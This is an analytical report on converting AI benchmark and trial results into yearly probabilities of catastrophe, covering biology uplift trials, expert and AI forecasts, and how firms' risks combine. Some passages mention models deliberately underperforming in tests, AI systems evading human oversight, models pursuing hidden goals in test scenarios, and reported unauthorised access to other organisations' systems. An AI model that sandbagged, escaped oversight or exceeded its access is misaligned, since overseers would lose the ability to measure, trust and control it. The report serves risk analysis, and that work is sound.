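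### From test scores to laboratory work

Both methods rely on benchmarks, which do not measure success in the real world. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmarks are most useful for showing whether an ability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely people are to use it or what would happen if they did. For example, neither benchmark in the cyber study tests whether a model can deceive people, yet the largest increase with the 2025 models was in phishing. The estimators had to infer a model's skill at deception from its skill at hacking.

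In biology, researchers have measured how far test scores can be from practical results. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026). Novices can also use this knowledge when the task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology tests to novices, ten from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with a background in science or technology. Novices with AI did better than both novices with only the internet and experts.

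The results were very different in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models did not have the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

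Uplift in a trial like this is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks, so the ratio was 0.79, an estimate that AI made success about a fifth less likely. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling.

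Too few people finished for the trial to measure the effect of AI precisely. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 per cent of its members managed to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

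If this estimate replaced the fivefold uplift in the invented example, the yearly probability would rise from 0.2 to only about 0.28 per cent. The range would run from 0.15 to 0.52 per cent, which includes values below 0.2, so the analyst could not be sure that the model increased the risk. If the same unknown ratio applied to three stages in a row, the uncertainty would grow, and the combined uplift could be anything from 0.4 to 18.

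The trial's ratio also covers only part of the pathway. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and they split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. Real attackers would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and fit the tasks together themselves, and AI's effect on those steps might be larger or smaller than its effect on the laboratory work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of such trials depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they do. Most participants in this trial were undergraduates, whose results may not predict how well a determined group with some training would do.

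The result also became outdated quickly. The participants started in June 2025 with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to them partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the labs had newer models, and Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2. People are also getting better at using AI. The trial therefore usefully measures what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, but it is a poor estimate of what they can do in late 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst case.

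Trials measure something close to the uplift used in the calculation, but the models tested are out of date before the results are ready. Analysts can instead score the newest model on a benchmark, but experts then have to guess what the score means in practice. The best use of trials may be to measure the error in those guesses, since a benchmark-based estimate that was much too high for the models of 2025 may well be too high for their successors.

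### Missing scenarios and linked steps

Even if every estimate in a pathway model were correct, the total would leave out attacks that nobody had modelled. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios cover only part of the 560 possible combinations, and attackers may invent methods outside all of them. SaferAI also assumes, for simplicity, that an attack within each scenario can succeed only by the routes it lists. Because its experts estimate averages, the ranges may underweight rare attacks that do enormous damage.

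Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe therefore thought many such models may produce lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a firm is over a limit, because adding the missing scenarios would only raise the figure, but it can't show that the firm is under the limit.

The result is a lower bound only if the modelled parts are not overestimated. The cyber study could overestimate them because it assumes that safeguards don't work and that defenders don't adopt new protections against AI. An analyst who leaves out some attacks and overestimates others cannot tell whether the total is too low or too high.

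The stages of an attack are also usually linked. A team skilled enough to get past one obstacle has a better chance at the next, and an AI model that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it. A risk model with *n* quantities has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could be linked, or 10 pairs for five quantities and 45 for ten. Estimating every link is rarely practical, so most risk models treat the quantities as independent.

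Differences in skill between teams can change the answer a great deal. The 0.0001 chance of success in the invented example could come from four stages, each with a 10 per cent chance (0.1⁴). If one attempt in a hundred comes from a highly skilled team with a 60 per cent chance at every stage, and the rest have about a 9.5 per cent chance, the average for each stage across all attempts is still 10 per cent. But the chance of completing all four is now about 0.0014, or 14 times as high, because the skilled teams are more likely to pass every stage. With 100 attempts a year, the probability of an attack rises from 1 per cent to about 13 per cent.

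SaferAI's method addresses part of this problem by asking experts to estimate the chance that an attacker passes each stage, given that they passed the one before. In this example, the correct estimates would rise from about 10 per cent to 13, 24 and 46 per cent across the four stages, because skilled teams make up a growing share of those remaining. Multiplying the experts' estimates gives the correct overall probability if they raise them this steeply.

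Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their risk model doesn't connect the chance of success with the number of attackers, although an easier attack should tempt more people to try it. If developers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities in testing, or if the model deliberately underperforms, the same error will also make every estimate that uses the test scores too low.

### Why loss of control has no comparable baseline

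A misuse model starts with people who might attack even without AI and estimates how much AI changes their chances of success. This approach does not work for loss of control, in which AI systems escape or undermine human oversight. Loss of control couldn't happen without AI, so its baseline probability is zero, and AI's effect can't be expressed as a multiple of that baseline.

With a baseline of zero, the whole risk is due to AI, so the analyst has nothing to subtract. But the analyst also lacks the evidence that a baseline normally provides. In the cyber models, past attacks provide starting values for the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and the experts only have to adjust them. For loss of control, they would have to estimate every value without a starting point. Even attempts are hard to count, because nobody knows in how many of its sessions a model would have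 both the opportunity and the tendency to evade oversight. Loss of control also lacks a standard catalogue of steps like the one for hacking.

Researchers can partly replace the missing history with tests. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tested 13 leading models in 20 contained scenarios where they could, for example, pursue hidden goals or undermine other AI agents. A score for warning signs in the models' behaviour correlated strongly with how often they failed in these scenarios (0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is good evidence that the score can rank models. But the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the failure rate doesn't show how often models would fail in ordinary use, or how often those failures would end in catastrophe.

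Real incidents have the same limitation. The cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems provide some evidence about the early steps of a pathway, but very little about the later steps that would have to follow for thousands of people to die.

Specialists disagree about whether the method can be extended to loss of control. Murray and colleagues believe it can, because loss of control also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, but they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites researchers who consider classic probabilistic methods unsuitable for complex systems that include AI and call for new ones. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) deliberately gives no estimate of the risk.

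Breaking loss of control into steps is still worthwhile because it shows which assumptions matter most, as it did with Anthropic's argument about misalignment. But when the probability of every step is a guess, their product has little more support than a direct estimate of the whole outcome, and takes far more work to produce.

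## Asking forecasters for the probability

An analyst can also ask forecasters directly for the probability of the harm, without working through the risk pathway. Researchers usually ask specialists or superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and some now ask AI systems. The question can be conditional, such as how likely an epidemic would be if a model had a certain ability, so that the answer attaches a probability to something like a capability threshold. It can also cover all developers at once, which gives a total without adding separate estimates.

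A direct estimate can account for attacks that nobody has modelled. But outsiders can't check the reasoning step by step, so they have to rely more on the forecasters' track record.

### From a virology test to an epidemic

The closest thing to a direct conversion is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The study asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how their answers would change if AI models had each of thirteen abilities.

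One condition was that a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting experiments. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent with no condition and 1.5 per cent if a model met this one in early 2026. Some other abilities raised the forecast about as much, and the generalists gave similar answers.

The study's 0.3 per cent baseline is the risk the experts expected in 2028, including the effect of whatever AI models would exist by then, rather than the risk in a world without AI. The difference of 1.2 percentage points also includes more than the effect of virology skill. If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, it would probably be ahead of expectations in other fields too, and some of the extra risk would come from those fields. An analyst who added 1.2 points for each dangerous ability would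 count the same general progress several times.

The two figures also imply something about how likely the experts thought the condition was. For any one forecaster, if *q* is the probability that a model meets the condition and *r* is the risk if none does, then:

0.3 = *q* × 1.5 + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be negative, *q* can't be more than 20 per cent, although group medians need not follow this formula exactly. The median respondent did expect the condition to be met only after 2030. But when the Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested models, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025.

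If the experts stood by their conditional answers, this news should have raised their forecast for 2028 from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. A later survey suggests that forecasters reacted less strongly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports how safeguards changed the forecasts. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over 0.3 per cent.

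A single developer couldn't credit that reduction to its own safeguards. Part of it comes from screening by other companies, and the scenario also required frontier models to be proprietary, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections. To estimate one firm's residual risk, an analyst would have to ask how much its own safeguards would lower the risk if its rivals kept their present ones.

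### How forecasters responded to a laboratory trial

For its newer survey, the Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than novices with only the internet. The respondents made their predictions before seeing the results, and Parry, Williams and colleagues report their answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

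| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents overestimated both the novices and the AI models. The virologists were the least accurate, but the groups were small, so some of the difference between them may be due to chance.

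The respondents also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The definition covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. The median was again 0.3 per cent, even though o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents and covered slightly different events, but it is a reason to doubt the first study's suggestion that forecasters' risk estimates become five times as high once the condition is met.

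The median also does not show how widely respondents disagreed. A quarter gave 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, so even the middle half of the answers differed by up to a factor of 200. These quartiles imply an average of at least about 0.33 per cent, and it could be much higher if a few people gave very large figures. An analyst who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the average. The median is safer if some of the extreme answers are careless, but it gives almost no weight to the possibility that the most worried respondents are right.

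After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the answers were closer together. However, respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the risk would change if a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, a little more than double, although the novices' success rate was five times higher with AI. In the invented pathway example, a fivefold increase in each attempt's chance of success raised the yearly risk almost fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.0 per cent. The forecasters probably expected a smaller effect because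 more capable novices would not change the risk from laboratory accidents or skilled teams. If a third of the risk rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same, the total would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

This conversion is more useful than the one based on the virology test because the trial measures practical work. A firm could repeat the trial with its own model and look up the forecasters' estimate for the result. But the respondents did not expect a large uplift soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 per cent for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent for one in 2030.

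### From hacking puzzles to malware

A single pass mark can't distinguish a model that barely passes from one that far exceeds it. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) instead tried to estimate a probability for each level of performance on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI later used in its models of cyberattacks.

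The experts considered only one step of an attack on a large American company, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way in tries to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25 per cent. The experts estimated the chance if the group had full access to a model that could solve a given puzzle but none harder. They did this for five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours.

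The experts estimated that the models of the time would raise the chance of success to 30 to 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40 to 65 per cent. If every other part of the attack stayed the same, the stronger model would make the risk from the attack 1.6 to 2.6 times as high.

These figures come from very few people. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those for misunderstanding what was asked. The experts had seven and a half minutes to study each puzzle and make a first estimate, then five minutes to discuss it. They saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some said this made them inclined to raise their answer each time.

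The range is wide largely because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. For the second-hardest puzzle, the final estimates were 55 to 60 per cent in one group and 33 per cent in the other. The first group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought that real malware involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles do not test. Murray and colleagues conclude that more hacking puzzles would not resolve this disagreement and recommend tests closer to real attacks.

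The method helps in comparing firms because an analyst could apply the same curve to every firm's score. But an error in the curve would then bias all the firms' estimates in the same direction.

### Estimates for the whole industry

The Institute also asks about AI as a whole. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer new questions each month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the May and June 2026 survey, which asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. With today's population, that would mean more than 800 million deaths.

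In September 2026 the Institute began asking AI models similar questions. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median answer of four leading models. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation, according to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population and has AI as its proximate cause.

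| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, no condition | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the panel's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Readers can combine these figures with their own probabilities for the scenarios. Someone who thinks the rapid scenario has a 50 per cent chance, and accepts the panel's 1 per cent risk for it, should put the risk by 2030 at at least 0.5 per cent, compared with the panel's 0.3 per cent.

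AIRO's forecast for the next twelve months was 0.01 per cent. At a constant rate, reaching 0.47 per cent by the end of 2030 would take about 0.11 per cent a year, eleven times as much, so most of the risk in the models' forecasts evidently comes later.

These catastrophes are far larger than the events in most developers' frameworks. The panel also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62 per cent by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. For the experts, this implies a probability of about 15 per cent by 2031, or roughly 3 to 4 per cent a year at a constant rate.

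That is close to the reference event of more than 50 deaths, but it covers much more than misuse of frontier models. Respondents most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Some of the AI involved might not come from a frontier developer.

AIRO also has smaller categories for epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment. An incident can qualify through deaths, illness or economic damage, so an analyst who wanted only deadly incidents could not use its figures for these categories. One of its levels is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which is $2.2 million per death. The limits in developers' frameworks and state laws imply $10 million or more per death, so AIRO counts a given financial loss as equivalent to more deaths than they do.

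Another survey produced much higher estimates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 per cent, assuming developers and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

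If the 18 risks were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be over 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). That is very hard to reconcile with the panel's estimate of 15 per cent by 2031 for an event with the same financial threshold and a much lower threshold for deaths. The risks certainly overlap, since the list includes competitive dynamics, which could contribute to many of the others. Respondents may also have counted losses that build up gradually, such as those from false information.

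News coverage can make it even less clear which event was forecast. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes one result as a one in five chance of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm". The first half of that phrase describes something like a capability threshold, and only the second half describes harm.

### Why an industry total cannot be divided among firms

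A forecast for the whole industry avoids overlap, because the forecaster counts an attack once even if the attacker uses two companies' models. The forecaster also doesn't need to know whether a criminal refused by one firm would go to another, as long as the estimate accounts for those who would.

The same feature makes the total hard to divide. An analyst who accepts AIRO's 0.47 per cent by 2030 could divide it equally among five firms, giving each about 0.09 per cent. Dividing it by number of users would put most of the risk on the firms with popular chatbots, while dividing it by capability would put most of it on the firms with the strongest models. The shares add up to 0.47 per cent under all three methods, and the forecast provides no basis for choosing among them.

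To choose between them, the analyst would need a model of how each firm's products contribute to harm. A forecaster could help by estimating the total risk if one firm withdrew all its models, but that estimate depends on what attackers would use instead and whether rivals would take over the firm's customers and researchers.

In AIRO's conditional forecasts, each AI model estimates how the risk would change if the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, were higher than expected in six months. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. These forecasts link risk to the most capable model in the industry, whichever company makes it, so they provide no information about the risk from a second firm with a slightly weaker model, or about the difference that one firm's safeguards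 make.

### How accurate the forecasters are

On ordinary questions, the best AI systems now predict about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this result on the Institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI models were not compared with people who had the same up-to-date information.

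That objection doesn't apply to a live contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human, but there is little reason to reject AIRO's figures just because AI models produced them.

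However, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and then suddenly turn, a weakness that matters for this subject. In simulated epidemics, the stronger models extended the growth too far and put their upper estimates much too high. They did better when steady growth was followed by the same kind of fall, so the fall alone was not the problem. In one extreme case, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s might stabilise, but still gave a middle forecast about seven million times too high.

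Scores on yes-or-no questions did not reveal this weakness, and most forecasting benchmarks use only such questions. Whether AIRO's headline catastrophe will happen is also a yes-or-no question, so the finding does not show that the 0.47 per cent estimate is too high. The weakness is a greater concern for forecasts of quantities that could grow rapidly and then stop, such as the damage from AI incidents.

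Human forecasters recently made the opposite mistake about AI itself. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd, who joined the Institute's panel and was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

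Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores, but their forecasts of catastrophe are not necessarily too low as well. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on overall employment and economic growth by now. In the laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated what test scores would mean in practice, expecting AI to be far more useful than it was.

These two errors affect unconditional and conditional forecasts differently. An unconditional forecast, such as the panel's 0.3 per cent, depends on both the speed of AI progress and its consequences, so the errors may partly cancel out, though nobody knows by how much. A forecast conditional on a test score avoids errors about when models will reach that score, but not errors about what the score means. When a model has already crossed a capability threshold, only the second kind of error matters for converting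 that threshold into a probability.

Forecasters have no record on AI-caused catastrophes, because none has occurred, and their records on common events are a poor substitute. Tournaments often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). If a rare event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, so a forecaster could overstate every rare risk tenfold and still win a tournament.

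Waiting for events to show which forecaster is right would take too long. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a deadly epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 1.5 per cent. Ten years without an epidemic would be only 1.13 times as likely if the first were right as if the second were. It would take about 250 years without one for the evidence to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. The AI models' estimates for 2050 in AIRO already differ by the same factor of five, from Opus 5's 1.5 per cent to Astra's 7.5 per cent.

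### Scenarios that nobody has imagined

Forecasters may also leave out kinds of disaster they haven't thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this as the central problem in estimating AI risk. Probability theory assumes that an analyst can describe the possible events and tell them apart. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, whereas frontier AI may cause harms that nobody has thought of yet.

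Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a regular process for moving events out of the last group. One team writes detailed scenarios that explain what causes the harm and what might limit it. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again.

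American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. For a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of material and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but these details let insurers work out which buildings and workers it would affect.

The mathematical model behind the proposal is a standard one from insurance. The total loss up to time *t* is:

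X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*)

Here N(*t*) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. An estimate based only on past events misses every kind of catastrophe that has not yet happened. In the model, adding imagined scenarios makes the estimate more complete and better calibrated if writing and assessing them does not take too many resources.

The process could also correct exaggerated fears, since an underwriter may find that a frightening story needs several unlikely things to happen. But detail can make a story more convincing while making the exact sequence of events less probable. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, which should help, although the underwriters would still have to read the stories. The underwriters would also have no past AI catastrophes to base a price on, so their probabilities would be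 judgements much like those of the Institute's experts.

The rate at which the total grows could help an analyst judge whether important scenarios are missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first twenty scenarios have a combined yearly probability of 0.5 per cent, the next twenty add 0.2 percentage points and the twenty after that add 0.02. The writers are then running out of important ideas, though perhaps only because they all think alike. If each new batch still added 0.5 points, any total would be much too low. Each scenario would also describe the model, its safeguards and how the attacker got access to it, so an analyst could judge which firms' products might be used in that way. A single figure for the whole industry does not allow this.

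## Adding the figures when firms' risks overlap

Once an analyst has a yearly probability for each firm, the total depends on how much the firms' risks overlap. Developers' frameworks are little help with this, because they mostly contain criteria for deciding whether one risk at a time is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often don't explain how to combine several risks, even for a single company's model. The formulas for combining probabilities are short and well established, but they can give very different totals, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of how the disasters would happen.

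### Formulas for the total

Let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the probabilities that each of *n* firms causes the reference event within a year. The total is the probability that at least one of them does. The simplest estimate is the sum:

P = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

The sum is exact if no two firms could cause the event in the same year. Otherwise it is too high, because it counts a year with two disasters twice. If the firms' risks are independent, the analyst multiplies together each firm's chance of getting through the year without a disaster and subtracts the result from one:

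P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, describe the idea that it is acceptable to ignore dependence as one of the most harmful myths in risk analysis. If nobody knows how the risks are related, an analyst can still calculate the limits within which the total must lie:

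largest single *p* ≤ P ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

If the sum is above 1, the upper limit is 1. The total equals the lower limit if the other firms have disasters only in years when the riskiest firm also has one.

For five firms that each have a risk of 1 per cent a year, the results are:

| How the five risks are related | At least one disaster | Two or more disasters | Expected number of disasters |
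|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | 5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Independent | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| All depend on one doubtful assumption | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.05 |
| All five happen together or not at all | 1% | 1% | 0.05 |

In the third row, the five firms all rely on the same assumption, for example that a certain kind of monitoring would catch a model trying to escape. There is a 90 per cent chance that the assumption is right and none of the firms has any risk. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong and each firm has a 10 per cent risk. Each firm's risk still averages 1 per cent, but the total is:

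0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 4.1 per cent

This is not far below the 4.9 per cent for independent risks, but the gap widens over longer periods. If the assumption is either right every year or wrong every year, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is just under 10 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for independent risks of the same size. An analyst who converts a yearly total into a ten-year one therefore needs to know whether the uncertainty is about luck, which changes every year, or about a fact that stays the same.

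When probabilities are small, adding them gives almost the same total as the formula for independent risks. The two methods differ more when risks are large. Five firms at 20 per cent each have a sum of 100 per cent but an independent total of 67 per cent. Developers' policies usually concern small probabilities, so whether the total is near the sum or near the lower limit matters more than which of the two methods is used.

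If each firm's figure is a range, the total is at least the largest of the lower ends and at most the sum of the upper ends. For the earlier five firms, each between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the total could therefore be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Not knowing the overlap widens the uncertainty in the total from a factor of ten to a factor of fifty.

### Expected numbers of events

The last column of the table is the same in every row, because expected numbers of events add exactly, whatever the dependence. If *N*₁ is the number of disasters that the first firm causes in a year, *N*₂ the number that the second causes, and so on, then:

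E(*N*₁ + *N*₂ + … + *N*ₙ) = E(*N*₁) + E(*N*₂) + … + E(*N*ₙ)

The expected number of disasters, E, is the average over many imagined repetitions of the year. If five firms each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, the expected number is 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years on average. This average is the same whether the risks are independent, in which case disasters mostly come one at a time, or the firms always fail together, in which case five come at once about every hundred years. The probability of at least one disaster is never higher than the expected number, so an analyst who knows nothing about how the risks depend on each other can still use the expected number as an upper limit.

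Nuclear engineers add average accident frequencies to combine risks from several reactors or several kinds of hazard. *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations*, guidance from the UN's nuclear agency (IAEA), explains that these averages can still be added when the same uncertain inputs affect all of them.

The figures can be added only if each event is counted once. The IAEA warns that separate risk models can overlap without anyone noticing. For example, one model may include power cuts caused by bad weather among a plant's ordinary faults, while another includes them among natural hazards. Similarly, if thieves used a stolen AI model in an attack, its developer might count the attack once as a security failure and again as misuse. Two developers might also each count the same attack if the attacker used both their models.

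For accidents and attacks that have a clear origin, the solution is to assign each event to one firm by a fixed rule, such as choosing the firm whose model the attacker used first. The rule may be unfair to that firm, but the total will be right.

### Why misuse contributions do not add

A firm that estimates its contribution to misuse usually compares the risk with and without its model rather than counting events, and the differences found by several firms need not sum to their combined effect. In the invented example of twenty groups planning biological attacks, the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent without AI and 1.0 per cent with help from one firm's model. Suppose five firms now offer equivalent models, and attackers gain nothing from having more than one.

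Together, the five firms raise the risk by 0.8 percentage points, but as in the earlier comparison of baselines, neither way of measuring their separate contributions gives that sum. Measuring each firm alone gives 0.8 points per firm, or 4 in total, because it counts the same twenty groups once for every firm. Measuring each firm against a world that already has the other four models gives a total of zero.

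Microsoft's framework also allows comparison with other companies' models, since it considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. Stelling and colleagues object that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk of a downloadable model as minimal if the model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but warns that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm the model could cause later. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with every other available model, because models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread.

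An analyst could make the contributions add up by assigning each successful attack to the model the attackers used. If the twenty groups were spread evenly over the five models, each firm would account for about 0.2 percentage points of the 1.0 per cent. About 0.04 of that would have happened without AI, which leaves 0.16 points per firm and 0.8 in total. However, this method requires evidence about which models attackers choose, and it doesn't show what would happen if a firm withdrew. In this example the total would stay at 1.0 per cent, because the groups using that firm's model would switch to one of the other four.

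Safeguards make the overlap harder to judge. Suppose every firm's safeguards block half the groups from getting help, so that each model alone would add 0.4 points. If all five firms refuse the same ten groups, the joint increase is also 0.4 points. But if each firm's refusals are unrelated to the others', a group that tries all five models has only a 1 in 32 chance (0.5⁵) of being refused by all of them. Nearly all the groups then get help from at least one model, and the joint increase is about 0.77 points, almost as much as with no safeguards.

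Each firm could truthfully report that it had halved its own risk in both cases. The public would be much safer in the first case, so an analyst needs to know whether attackers who fail with one model tend to succeed with another. Companies could measure this by trying the same attacks on several firms' models, which would be more informative than five separate refusal rates.

### Dividing a joint risk among firms

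The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is a way to divide a joint result among those who contributed to it. Imagine that the firms release their models one after another in a random order, and that each firm is responsible for the increase in risk at the moment its model arrives. A firm's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders. In symbols, with *v*(S) as the risk when the models of the firms in group S are available, firm *i*'s share is:

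φᵢ = average over all orders of [*v*(firms before *i*, and *i*) − *v*(firms before *i*)]

In the example without safeguards, whichever firm comes first adds 0.8 points and the other four add nothing. Each firm comes first in a fifth of the orders, so its share is 0.16 points. The five shares always add up to the joint increase, which is not true of either simpler measure.

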